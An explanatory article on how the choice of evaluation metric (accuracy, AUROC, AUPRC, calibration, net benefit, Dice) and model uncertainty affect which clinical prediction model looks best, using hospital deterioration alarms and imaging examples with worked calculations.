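# Goal metrics, evaluation metrics and model uncertainty in machine learning

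## What are goal metrics and evaluation metrics, and what is uncertain about a model?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its developers want it to achieve something in the world, such as helping nurses reach the right patient in time. The goal metric is the quantity that would measure how well the model serves that purpose, whether or not anyone can compute it yet. The evaluation metric is the number developers use to compare versions of the model while they build it, long before any nurse has used it. A metric mismatch is a difference between the two metrics that can change which model looks best.

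"Goal metric" is not a standard term. *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026) refers to a medical model's "true goal" and calls the number used to guide its development a "figure of merit". *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) discusses the gap between goal and metric under the heading "Metrics that do not reflect what we want".

### From fewer deaths to a score

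Suppose a hospital wants fewer patients to die on its general wards. Some patients there get worse over several hours before anyone notices, so the hospital asks for a model that reads the electronic record and alerts the nurses. A sensible goal metric would be the number of deaths this alarm prevents per 1,000 admissions. To measure that, the hospital has to run the alarm on some wards but not others and compare the death rates. Old records can't show how many deaths the alarm prevents, because they were made before the hospital had it.

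Old records don't show whether a patient was getting worse and a nurse could have helped, so the developers pick a target variable, a recorded event that the model will learn to predict. Three papers all call this event deterioration but define it differently. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe an alarm that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Their target is death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, point out that a transfer also reflects the clinician's judgement and how full or well staffed the intensive care unit is. Their alarm counts a transfer only if, within 12 hours, the child died or needed intubation, new breathing support or drugs to keep the circulation going.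 *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* uses death or cardiac arrest at any time during the stay, and takes the arrests from diagnosis codes.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn a patient's data into a prediction, to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded events. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the log loss, or cross-entropy. If the model gives a patient a probability *p* of deteriorating, the loss is −log *p* when the patient deteriorates and −log(1 − *p*) when the patient does not. For a patient who deteriorates, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. In a neural network, the training procedure averages these losses, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes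 those changes and repeats the process.

This method needs a loss with a useful slope. The number of patients the alarm catches doesn't have one, because it stays flat while the parameters shift a little, then jumps by one. Delahunt and colleagues note that losses usually have to be differentiable, which can stop developers from fitting them to concrete clinical requirements. The log loss also penalizes a prediction of 0.1 for a patient who deteriorates as much as a prediction of 0.9 for one who does not, though missing a death is worse than making an unnecessary trip to the bedside. This would not matter if the model's probabilities were perfectly correct, since the hospital could decide afterwards how high a risk should trigger the alarm. But real models are imperfect, and the loss influences where their errors occur.

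The training task can also differ somewhat from the task in use for ordinary practical reasons. Churpek and colleagues divided each hospital stay into 8-hour blocks and trained eCARTv5 to predict an event within the next 8 hours, after removing examples until half of those left ended in an event. On the ward, the alarm covers the next 24 hours, and they report that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate. They had good reasons for both steps. The blocks stop sicker patients, whom nurses measure more often, from dominating the data, and they removed examples because models built from decision trees can do badly when the event is rare.

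### Choosing among the candidates

Training does not determine the architecture, the hyperparameters or the random seed. The architecture is the kind and layout of the model, such as a neural network with a certain number of layers, or a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it (as in eCARTv5). Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix outside training, such as the number of trees, the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) or the number of rounds before training stops. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. In a neural network, it typically fixes the initial parameters and the order in which the examples arrive. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats the seed as an input to the learning method, alongside the data. The method returns the same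 model whenever the data and seed are the same, but may return a different one if the seed changes.

To compare the candidates fairly, developers need data from patients the model has not learned from, because a flexible model can memorise its examples. They usually split the records into three sets. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) credits Ripley with setting out this scheme in 1996. Developers fit the parameters on the training set, choose settings such as the size of a neural network on the validation set, and use the test set only to assess the finished model. When data are scarce, they often replace the fixed validation set with cross-validation. They split the development data into, say, five parts, train on four and score the model on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used once for scoring.

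The word "validation" can be confusing because in medicine it often means the final check of a finished tool, which machine-learning engineers call testing. Churpek and colleagues use it in the medical sense, so their "validation" hospitals are a test set in Ripley's terms. Varoquaux and Cheplygina insist that developers set the test data aside at the start and never use them to choose hyperparameters. Otherwise, the final score partly measures how extensively the developers searched for good hyperparameters.

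Choosing among trained models also requires a metric, usually the validation loss, which is the same loss used in training but computed on the validation set. Delahunt and colleagues attribute this habit partly to convenience, since common software applies the same loss to both sets automatically. But comparing finished models requires no slopes, so any metric that a computer can calculate will work. For eCARTv5, the developers chose the hyperparameters that gave the highest AUROC, a measure of ranking, in five-fold cross-validation. They fitted the parameters to a different quantity, and neither quantity was the number of deaths.

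### What the reported numbers count

Suppose the hospital tests its finished alarm on the records of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorated. The prevalence, the share of patients who have the event, is then 5%. The alarm goes off when the predicted risk passes a threshold the hospital picked.

| | Deteriorated | Did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
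| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alarm goes off, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it stays silent, 855 of 950, or 90%. A nurse who hears the alarm cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%.

That figure depends heavily on prevalence. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity yield 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 7% of alarms are correct. Prevalence was similarly low for the children's alarm. In the test data of Tweedy and colleagues, 0.9% of stays ended in the target event. At a specificity of 90%, the alarm caught 74% of the events a day ahead, and 7% of its warnings were correct.

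Raising the alarm threshold lowers sensitivity and raises positive predictive value. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues report a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0% at a moderate threshold, against 38.6% and 14.2% at a higher one. They counted every score separately, and the typical stay in the older records produced 46 scores. Their resampling check suggested that the repeated scores did not distort the comparison with rival alarms. But the 9.0% is the share of high scores that were correct, which is different from the share of calls to a nurse that were correct, and the hospital's workload depends on the calls.

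AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. For example, if two patients who deteriorated had predicted risks of 0.60 and 0.20, and five who did not had 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, there would be ten pairs of a case and a non-case. The patient at 0.60 outranks all five non-cases and the one at 0.20 outranks three, so the AUROC is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the older records, eCARTv5 reached 0.834, compared with 0.766 for the National Early Warning Score, a widely used points system.

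AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a surgeon who followed the new figures would withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk.

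That error shows up in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the alarm is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients it gives a 10% risk should deteriorate. If 20 do, the model underestimates their risk, even if it ranks them well. When Churpek and colleagues ran eCARTv5 on new admissions, predicted and observed rates agreed closely at low scores, but at high scores more patients deteriorated than the model predicted.

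Van Calster and colleagues call it inappropriate to conclude from good discrimination (ranking) and good calibration that a model is fit to guide decisions, because neither measure accounts for the consequences of a miss or a false alarm. Discussing their own results, eCARTv5's developers write that a high AUROC may not improve patients' outcomes, because the event must be preventable and clinicians must respond with actions that save lives. They also could not separate expected transfers to intensive care from unexpected ones, so an alarm counts as correct even when it predicts a transfer that doctors had already planned.

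### Chance, ignorance and "model uncertainty"

Even if the alarm correctly gives a patient a 30% risk of deteriorating, nobody knows whether that patient will deteriorate. This is aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice), which comes from chance in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, in this case about whether 30% is the right figure.

Epistemic uncertainty can be large. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 500 patients, then repeated the process 10,000 times on resampled versions of those records. One patient's estimated risk was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. The same method on 40,830 patients gave much more stable estimates. More records of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty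 but not the randomness in the outcome.

The most widely used formula for separating the two relies on entropy, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. With an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task, it reads:

epistemic = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If two models both give a patient 50%, the average prediction and each model's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is zero, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance. If one model gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, but each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the formula attributes the whole bit to lack of knowledge. Bickford Smith and colleagues object that, with limited data, the two terms only estimate what more data could and could not resolve, and may be badly wrong. They also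 find that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in several incompatible ways.

The border between chance and ignorance can also shift. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that seemed irreducible. If the hospital adds a blood test to the alarm's inputs, some of the uncertainty that seemed due to chance may turn out to have come from missing information.

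"Model uncertainty" normally means the part of epistemic uncertainty that concerns the model's parameters and structure, but authors define it differently. Riley and colleagues use the phrase for uncertainty in the parameters. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses it as a synonym for epistemic uncertainty and includes doubt about where the model is valid. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, also include the choice of framework, such as logistic regression or a neural network, the training procedure, and the hyperparameters. They know of no work on quantifying model uncertainty that covers the choice of framework.

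Even that broad list omits the hospital's main worry, which is whether an alarm tuned to rank transfers prevents any deaths. Its developers could still be unsure of this if they knew every parameter exactly and how each would change with other data. From here on, "model uncertainty" therefore has the wider meaning of uncertainty about whether the chosen model does what people want from it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) offers some precedent for including the metric, as it lists "inadequate evaluation metrics" among the sources of uncertainty in clinical models.

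In this wider sense, the hospital has three separate questions to ask. The first is whether the metric is right. The alarm with the higher AUROC may be worse at the threshold the nurses use, or may have a lower net benefit, which weighs false alarms against correct ones. The second is whether the target variable is right, since an alarm could predict transfers very well but mostly find patients whom the doctors were about to move anyway. The third is whether the score determines how the model behaves. In an illustration on deep vein thrombosis, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports models with similar overall performance whose predictions for individual patients varied widely. A development procedure is underspecified if it can return many such models, which perform equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere.

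## How does the choice of evaluation metric change which model looks best?

Every evaluation metric turns a model's correct and incorrect predictions into one number, but different metrics weight errors differently. If two models make different errors, changing the metric can therefore reverse their ranking, even though the patients and predictions stay the same. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should expect metrics to disagree.

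### Two alarms, one group of patients

Suppose a hospital compares two deterioration alarms on the records of 10,000 patients, 500 of whom deteriorated. Each alarm has a fixed cut-off. Alarm A goes off for 775 patients and finds 300 of the 500 cases. Alarm B goes off for 2,300 patients and finds 400.

| | Alarm A | Alarm B | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| False alarms | 475 | 1,900 | 0 |
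| Accuracy | 93.25% | 80% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F1 score | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Net benefit at *p* = 10% | 0.0247 | 0.0189 | 0 |
| Net benefit at *p* = 2% | 0.0290 | 0.0361 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of patients the alarm classifies correctly. A scores much higher than B, but having no alarm scores higher than both because it is correct for all 9,500 patients who did not deteriorate. Accuracy weights a missed case and a false alarm equally, so an alarm that saves lives can lower accuracy when cases are rare.

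Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, while B has 80% for both, so B scores higher (80% against 77.5%). Because there are 19 non-cases for every case here, finding one extra case raises balanced accuracy as much as 19 extra false alarms lower it. That ratio depends only on how common cases are, not on how much a missed case or a false alarm matters to patients. On a ward where 1% of patients deteriorate, one extra case found would offset 99 extra false alarms.

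The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. A has a much higher F1 score, which is not affected by the number of patients for whom the alarm correctly did not sound.

Accuracy also ignores the probabilities a model gives to the diagnoses it doesn't choose. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort for whom a model gives acid reflux a probability of 52% and three dangerous causes a combined 30%. If the patient has reflux, the model's answer counts as correct. But with the death rates assumed in the example, a patient with these probabilities has a 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, compared with 0.1% for someone known to have reflux. A model that gave the dangerous causes only 1% could have the same accuracy.

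### Net benefit and decision curves

To choose between A and B, the hospital needs to know how many needless bedside visits it would accept in order to find one more case. Suppose its clinicians think a visit becomes worthwhile once a patient's risk reaches 10%. Among 100 patients at exactly that risk, 10 will deteriorate and 90 will not, so the good done by visiting the 10 just balances the harm of visiting the 90. One needless visit therefore does a ninth as much harm as a useful visit does good. If *p* is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, the ratio of harm to benefit is *p*/(1 − *p*), and this gives the formula for net benefit:

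net benefit = TP/*N* − FP/*N* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of true positives (cases found), FP is the number of false positives (false alarms) and *N* is the number of patients. At *p* = 10%, A scores 300/10,000 − 475/10,000 × 1/9 = 0.0247, equivalent to finding 247 cases per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. B scores 0.0189, so A is better. At *p* = 2%, a false alarm weighs only 1/49 as much as a case found, and B is better, scoring 0.0361 to A's 0.0290.

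The preferred model changes near 6.6%. B finds 100 more cases than A but raises 1,425 more false alarms, or 14.25 for each extra case. A hospital should choose B if it would accept more than 14.25 false alarms per extra case, and A if it would accept fewer.

The hospital could also visit everyone or no one. Visiting no one always has a net benefit of zero. Visiting everyone has a net benefit of 0.0306 at *p* = 2%, which is higher than alarm A's. In this example, the best choice is to visit everyone if *p* is below about 1.3%, use alarm B from there to 6.6%, use alarm A from 6.6% to about 39%, and visit no one above that.

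A decision curve plots net benefit against *p* for each model and for the two blanket policies. The cut-off normally equals *p*, so at *p* = 10% the analyst counts every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10% as positive. A and B have fixed cut-offs, so their curves would show only the alarms' net benefit at those cut-offs.

Van Calster and colleagues calculated net benefit for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery from a risk of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery on every woman would score 0.43. So although ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91, its gain over operating on everyone is equivalent to only about 1.4 more correctly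 treated tumours per 100 women. The gain is small because nearly half the women had cancer, so a surgeon willing to accept nine unnecessary operations per tumour would do fairly well without a model. At a threshold of 40%, operating on everyone would score only 0.14, so a model could improve on it by much more.

### What each metric assumes

Other metrics also contain a trade-off between misses and false alarms, but usually nobody has stated it.

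| Metric | Prevalence | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | As in the test data | A miss and a false alarm cost the same |
| Balanced accuracy | Sets the trade-off | Equivalent to *p* = prevalence |
| AUROC | No direct effect on the score | None stated; covers all cut-offs |
| Precision-recall area | A lower prevalence lowers the score | None stated; false alarms at high cut-offs count most |
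| Brier score | As in the test data | Averages over every *p* from 0% to 100% |
| Net benefit | As in the test data, unless recalculated | Stated, as one *p* or a range |

The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every cut-off, and AUPRC is the area under it. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how closely AUROC and AUPRC are related. Both can be calculated by setting the cut-off at each case's score in turn and finding the share of non-cases that score higher. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these shares. For AUPRC, each share is first divided by the proportion of all patients who score above the cut-off. The average of the results is then multiplied by the proportion of non-cases in the data and subtracted from 1. Few patients score above a high cut-off, so the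 division gives false alarms there much more weight.

If ten patients are ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk, with cases in second and ninth place, the AUROC is 0.50 and the AUPRC, calculated in the usual way as average precision, is 0.36. Moving the case in second place to first raises AUROC to 0.56 and AUPRC to 0.61. Moving the case in ninth place to eighth instead also raises AUROC to 0.56, but it raises AUPRC only to 0.38. So a developer who selects by AUPRC will tend to choose models that do well among the patients with the highest scores.

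AUROC also has a hidden weighting. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proves that the AUROC of a calibrated model reflects its accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences, which the model's own scores determine. Two models trained on the same data can therefore be averaged over different ranges, and no one chose either range to match the prevalence in the clinic.

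The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score penalizes wrong probabilities, but many of these errors don't affect decisions. If a patient's true risk is 90% and the model predicts 60%, the error adds 0.09 to that patient's expected score. If the true risk is 3% and the model predicts 12%, the error adds only 0.008. A surgeon who operates when the predicted risk is at least 10% would make the right decision despite the first error, but the second would lead to an operation that the true risk doesn't justify.

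*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the ADNEX preprint, judges 32 measures by two criteria. The first is whether the measure is proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. The second is whether it either measures only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and F1 meets neither. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the other classification measures are improper at nearly every threshold that matters to a clinician.

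ADNEX underestimated risk in these 894 women, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a simple adjustment that leaves the ranking unchanged. Every strictly proper measure improved, and AUROC stayed the same. But nearly all the summary classification measures, which include accuracy and F1, became markedly worse at the 10% threshold, because the higher probabilities pushed more women with benign tumours over it. A developer choosing by F1, an improper measure, would have kept the uncorrected probabilities.

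For medical decisions, they recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event. Only net benefit measures whether using the model leads to better decisions, while the others help explain why a model does well or badly.

### Should rare events change the metric?

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is better than AUROC for comparing models when cases are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

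Their main objection is that the rarity of cases does not determine which errors matter. In early cancer screening, a missed cancer is very harmful and doctors use a low threshold, so the errors that matter most are cancer cases with low scores. Correcting those errors improves AUPRC the least. They recommend AUPRC for problems such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top few candidates go forward and a false positive wastes money. Van Calster and colleagues also distinguish prevalence from the harm an error causes, which depends on the decision being made, so a rare disease can require either a high or a low threshold.

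AUPRC can also favour one group of patients over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, in which 5% and 1% of people were cases, and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by AUPRC improved it in the group with more cases and worsened it in the other. The evidence from real data is weaker. They trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and race, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. AUPRC favoured the group with more cases more strongly as the difference in prevalence grew, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons.

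Not everyone accepts this. In their *ESR Essentials* recommendations for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) call AUPRC far more informative than AUROC when prevalence is low, because the many true negatives can make AUROC misleadingly high. They also strongly recommend F1 over accuracy if fewer than 40% of patients have the disease.

Supporters of AUPRC are right that a radiologist who sees an AUROC of 0.95 may not realise that most of the tool's alerts will be false. But this doesn't make AUPRC better for choosing between models, because someone misled by a high AUROC can still see which of two models scores higher. The radiologist could learn what share of alerts to believe from the positive predictive value at the planned cut-off and local prevalence. In the two-alarm example, F1 improves on accuracy by ranking having no alarm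 last, but it still puts A well ahead of B, even though a hospital with a 2% threshold would do better with B.

### Rankings that changed in published studies

Biomedical imaging competitions offer many examples, because several teams submit results for the same images. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 competitions with 549 tasks. The organisers used 97 different metrics and usually gave no reason for their choice. Most tasks were segmentation, in which an algorithm outlines a structure such as a tumour.

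The Hausdorff distance, a common segmentation metric, is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A variant ignores the most distant 5% of points so that a few stray pixels cannot determine the score. Researchers re-ranked the teams in the 2015 segmentation competitions under both versions. In one task, the algorithm that placed tenth and last under the original version came first under the variant.

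In some tasks, changing how the scores for individual images were combined, for example by using the median instead of the mean, also changed almost every team's rank. In 13 comparisons between experts who had drawn reference outlines for the same images, replacing one expert's outlines with another's changed the ranking 15% of the time under the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, and 46% of the time under the Hausdorff distance.

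Some of this instability has little to do with metrics. The median task had 20 test cases, and in one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if a single case had been left out. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found a similar problem in eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle, a competition website. In five of them, a team's score typically changed more between two test sets than the winner's lead over the team at the edge of the top 10%. It hardly matters which of two algorithms that close is ranked first. A reversal matters when the models would lead to substantially different care, as A and B would.

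In *Applicability Area*, Liu, Wei and Lehmann studied how the ranking of models for clinical decisions changes with the metric. Their measure, the applicability area, is the range of prevalences for which using the model beats both treating everyone and treating no one, added up over all possible cut-offs. Its maximum is 1. They trained 40 models to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage, combining five algorithms with eight assumptions about how much the benefit of treatment outweighs the harm. The model with the largest applicability area, 0.286, ranked 23rd by AUROC.

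The drop to 23rd place exaggerates the disagreement between the two metrics. Eight of the models ahead of the winner on AUROC were versions of the same logistic regression with different cost assumptions, and their AUROCs all lay between 0.832 and 0.835. The cost assumption also affects the applicability area, so the 40 areas are not all directly comparable. A fairer comparison includes only models with the same cost assumption as the winner. Three of these had higher AUROCs than the winner (0.822 to 0.835, against 0.795) but smaller areas (0.217 to 0.252), so the metrics still disagree about which model is best, though less strongly.

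The applicability area also has a weakness, because it includes cut-offs that no hospital would use. In the same study, a kidney disease model had an AUROC of 1.000 but an applicability area of zero. A model that ranks every patient correctly makes no errors at the right cut-off, so a tiny area means only that few of the possible cut-offs work.

### When annotators disagree about the answer

The metrics so far require every patient to be labeled as either a case or not, but experts disagree about many images. Developers usually take a majority vote, so an image that six of ten experts call positive counts the same as one that all ten call positive.

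Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, keep the individual votes instead of reducing them to a majority label. An image with six positive votes out of ten counts as 0.6 of a case and 0.4 of a non-case. Their "soft" AUROC compares pairs of images as usual, but weights each pair according to the votes. If a model wrongly ranks an image with no positive votes above one with ten, the mistake has a weight of 1. If it ranks an image with four positive votes above one with six, the weight is 0.2, the difference between the two shares. Majority voting would give both mistakes the same weight.

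The researchers tested four image-recognition networks on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays. Switching to soft metrics often changed the order of the networks and sometimes the winner. VGG-16, the oldest of the four, came first on three of the X-ray tasks. In a separate test on finding faulty images in a dataset, the best method stayed the same, but a method for finding wrong labels fell from second place to near the bottom. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations, soft metrics gave more consistent rankings than ordinary metrics.

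These results show that handling disagreement differently can change the ranking, but not that the new winner is better for patients. The main comparison included only four networks, so a small change in scores can easily reorder them. The skin-lesion ratings also came from groups of students, whose disagreements may not resemble those of dermatologists. Votes measure only how much annotators disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, the soft score will contain it too. Even a recorded outcome that everyone agrees on can be the wrong target.

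### Matching the metric to the problem

After the competition survey, a large international group of researchers developed a procedure for choosing metrics in image analysis (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022, *Metrics Reloaded*). The group reached its recommendations through a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions until they approach agreement. An online tool guides users through the steps.

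The user first identifies whether the model should classify a whole image, find objects, label every pixel, or outline each object separately. The user then fills in a "problem fingerprint", a structured list of properties that affect the choice of metric. It covers what matters to the doctor or biologist (such as an object's boundary, volume or centre), the size and shape of the objects, how rare each class is, and whether the algorithm might return nothing. A decision tree uses these answers to select a set of suitable metrics, with warnings about known problems. Finally, the user gets guidance on applying the metrics to the data.

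Suppose a scan contains one tumour of 1,000 pixels and three of 10 pixels each, and an algorithm outlines the large one perfectly but misses the other three. The Dice coefficient is twice the overlap between the algorithm's area and the true area, divided by the sum of the two areas. Here it is 2,000/2,030, or 0.985, which is close to the maximum of 1 even though the algorithm missed three of the four tumours. If the doctor wants to know how many tumours there are, this is a detection problem, and the metric should count tumours rather than pixels.

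Even when outlining is the right task, Dice is a poor choice for very small structures. Missing one pixel lowers the score to 0.86 for a four-pixel lesion, but only to 0.9995 for a 1,000-pixel lesion. A suitable metric can also mislead if its values are averaged badly. Suppose an algorithm scores 0.9 on 900 images from one hospital and 0.5 on 100 images from another. The average over images is 0.86, but the average over hospitals is 0.70, which is a better guide to what a third hospital might expect.

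*Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) attributes much of the failure of medical AI methods to reach the clinic to poor validation. The procedure should help, because it makes users describe their needs before they see any scores. But it relies on expert agreement about how metrics behave, and experts can agree on a metric without knowing whether a higher value leads to healthier patients.

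### Whose threshold, and how would anyone know it?

One objection to net benefit is that people disagree about *p*. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights may differ between patients, clinicians and health systems. When they consulted them about ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave acceptable thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour at a threshold of 5%, and up to 1.5 at 40%.

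Decision curves partly solve this problem because people need to agree only on a range for *p*. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either blanket policy at every *p* between 5% and 40%, so clinicians who disagree about *p* within that range can still agree that the model helps. If the curves cross within the range, as they do for A and B between 2% and 10%, no single model is best for everyone. The hospital must then decide how much a missed case matters compared with a false alarm, or let different wards use different alarms.

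A harder objection is that clinicians may not know their own thresholds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers find these trade-offs difficult to quantify and have avoided stating them. It can help to ask clinicians how many needless visits they would accept to find one more case, instead of asking for a probability, though their answers will still be rough. Choosing another metric does not avoid the problem. A developer who selects by accuracy has in effect set *p* to 50%, and one who selects by balanced accuracy has set it to the prevalence. Few clinicians would defend either figure if asked, so a rough range from people who know the patients is still better.

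Net benefit also depends on the predicted probabilities being right, because a decision curve uses *p* itself as the cut-off. An alternative, expected cost, fixes how much worse one error is than the other and then finds the cut-off that minimizes the expected harm. When a missed cancer was counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best cut-off for ADNEX was 6% instead of the 10% a decision curve would use, which suggests that the model's predicted risks were too low. Expected cost suits a hospital that will adjust the cut-off to its own patients, but net benefit is more realistic if doctors will take the predicted risks at face value.

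Liu and colleagues, like Flores and colleagues, also criticize the usual calculation for assuming that prevalence is the same in the clinic as in the test data. A difference in prevalence can change which model looks better. Suppose A and B keep their sensitivity and specificity but move to a hospital where 10% of patients deteriorate. At *p* = 10%, B now scores 0.060 and A scores 0.055, though A was clearly better when the prevalence was 5%.

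Flores and colleagues propose a score for cases where the prevalence is uncertain. The user fixes the cost of errors and gives a lowest and a highest plausible prevalence. The score adjusts the model's predictions to each prevalence in that range and averages the resulting net benefit. The average is weighted evenly over the log odds of prevalence, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half its weight on each side of 1 in 1,000. To compute the score, the user clips the adjusted probabilities at the ends of the range and calculates their log loss, so that errors outside the range do not affect the result.

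For the two fixed alarms, a simpler version without adjusted predictions shows how the limits matter. With *p* = 10% and a prevalence between 2% and 10%, the average is 0.0249 for A and 0.0191 for B. If the upper limit is 20%, B is slightly ahead, with 0.0444 to A's 0.0435. The hospital therefore has to consider which patients it expects, but it doesn't need to know the exact prevalence.

The same approach can separate problems that don't show up in AUROC. Flores and colleagues examined predictions of death in hospital from APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care. AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but their predicted risks were badly calibrated, while those for white patients were almost perfectly calibrated. When the researchers compared the groups at equal prevalence, accuracy was also lower for African American patients. The public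 dataset contained too few African American patients to tell whether this holds more widely, so the example mainly shows that AUROC can be higher for the group with worse predictions.

Models can be compared by their average performance over a range of thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives versions of the Brier score and log loss that cover only a plausible range of costs, and presents them as an answer to the complaint that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds nobody would use. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, an editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, likewise recommends selecting models by their average net benefit over clinically meaningful thresholds, and reporting net benefit for several credible prevalences.

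An average is convenient when two curves cross because it gives a single winner, but you have to decide how to weight the thresholds. Suppose the clinicians' thresholds for the two alarms run from 2% to 14%. If every percentage point counts equally, A leads by 0.0026. If the weight is spread evenly over the log odds, low thresholds count more and B leads by 0.0002. That second margin is two cases per 10,000 patients, so the hospital could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as whether its nurses have time to answer 2,300 calls instead of 775.

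## What happens when a model is tuned on a stand-in for the goal?

A good metric for the final comparison helps only if at least one of the candidate models is good. By then, developers have already trained and tuned every candidate, usually on a metric that is easier to compute than the one they care about. In medical imaging, they often use a score for small units, such as single cells or video frames, while the doctor has to decide about a whole patient.

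### From objects to patients

Suppose a program checks 200 blood cells per patient for parasites, and one flagged cell makes the patient positive. A healthy patient gets a negative result only if the program is right about all 200 cells. Even with a specificity of 99% per cell, the chance of that is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, if errors are independent, so 87% of healthy patients would get a positive result. To give 90% of them a negative result, the program would need a specificity of 99.95% per cell.

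The score per patient depends not only on the score per cell but also on the rule for combining cells and on how errors are distributed among patients. If a patient counts as positive only when at least five cells are flagged, 99% specificity per cell gives about 95% per patient, but the program will then miss infected people in whom it finds only a few parasites. Errors may also cluster. If a tenth of healthy patients have badly stained slides with 20 false alarms each, and the rest have none, specificity is still 99% per cell but 90% per patient.

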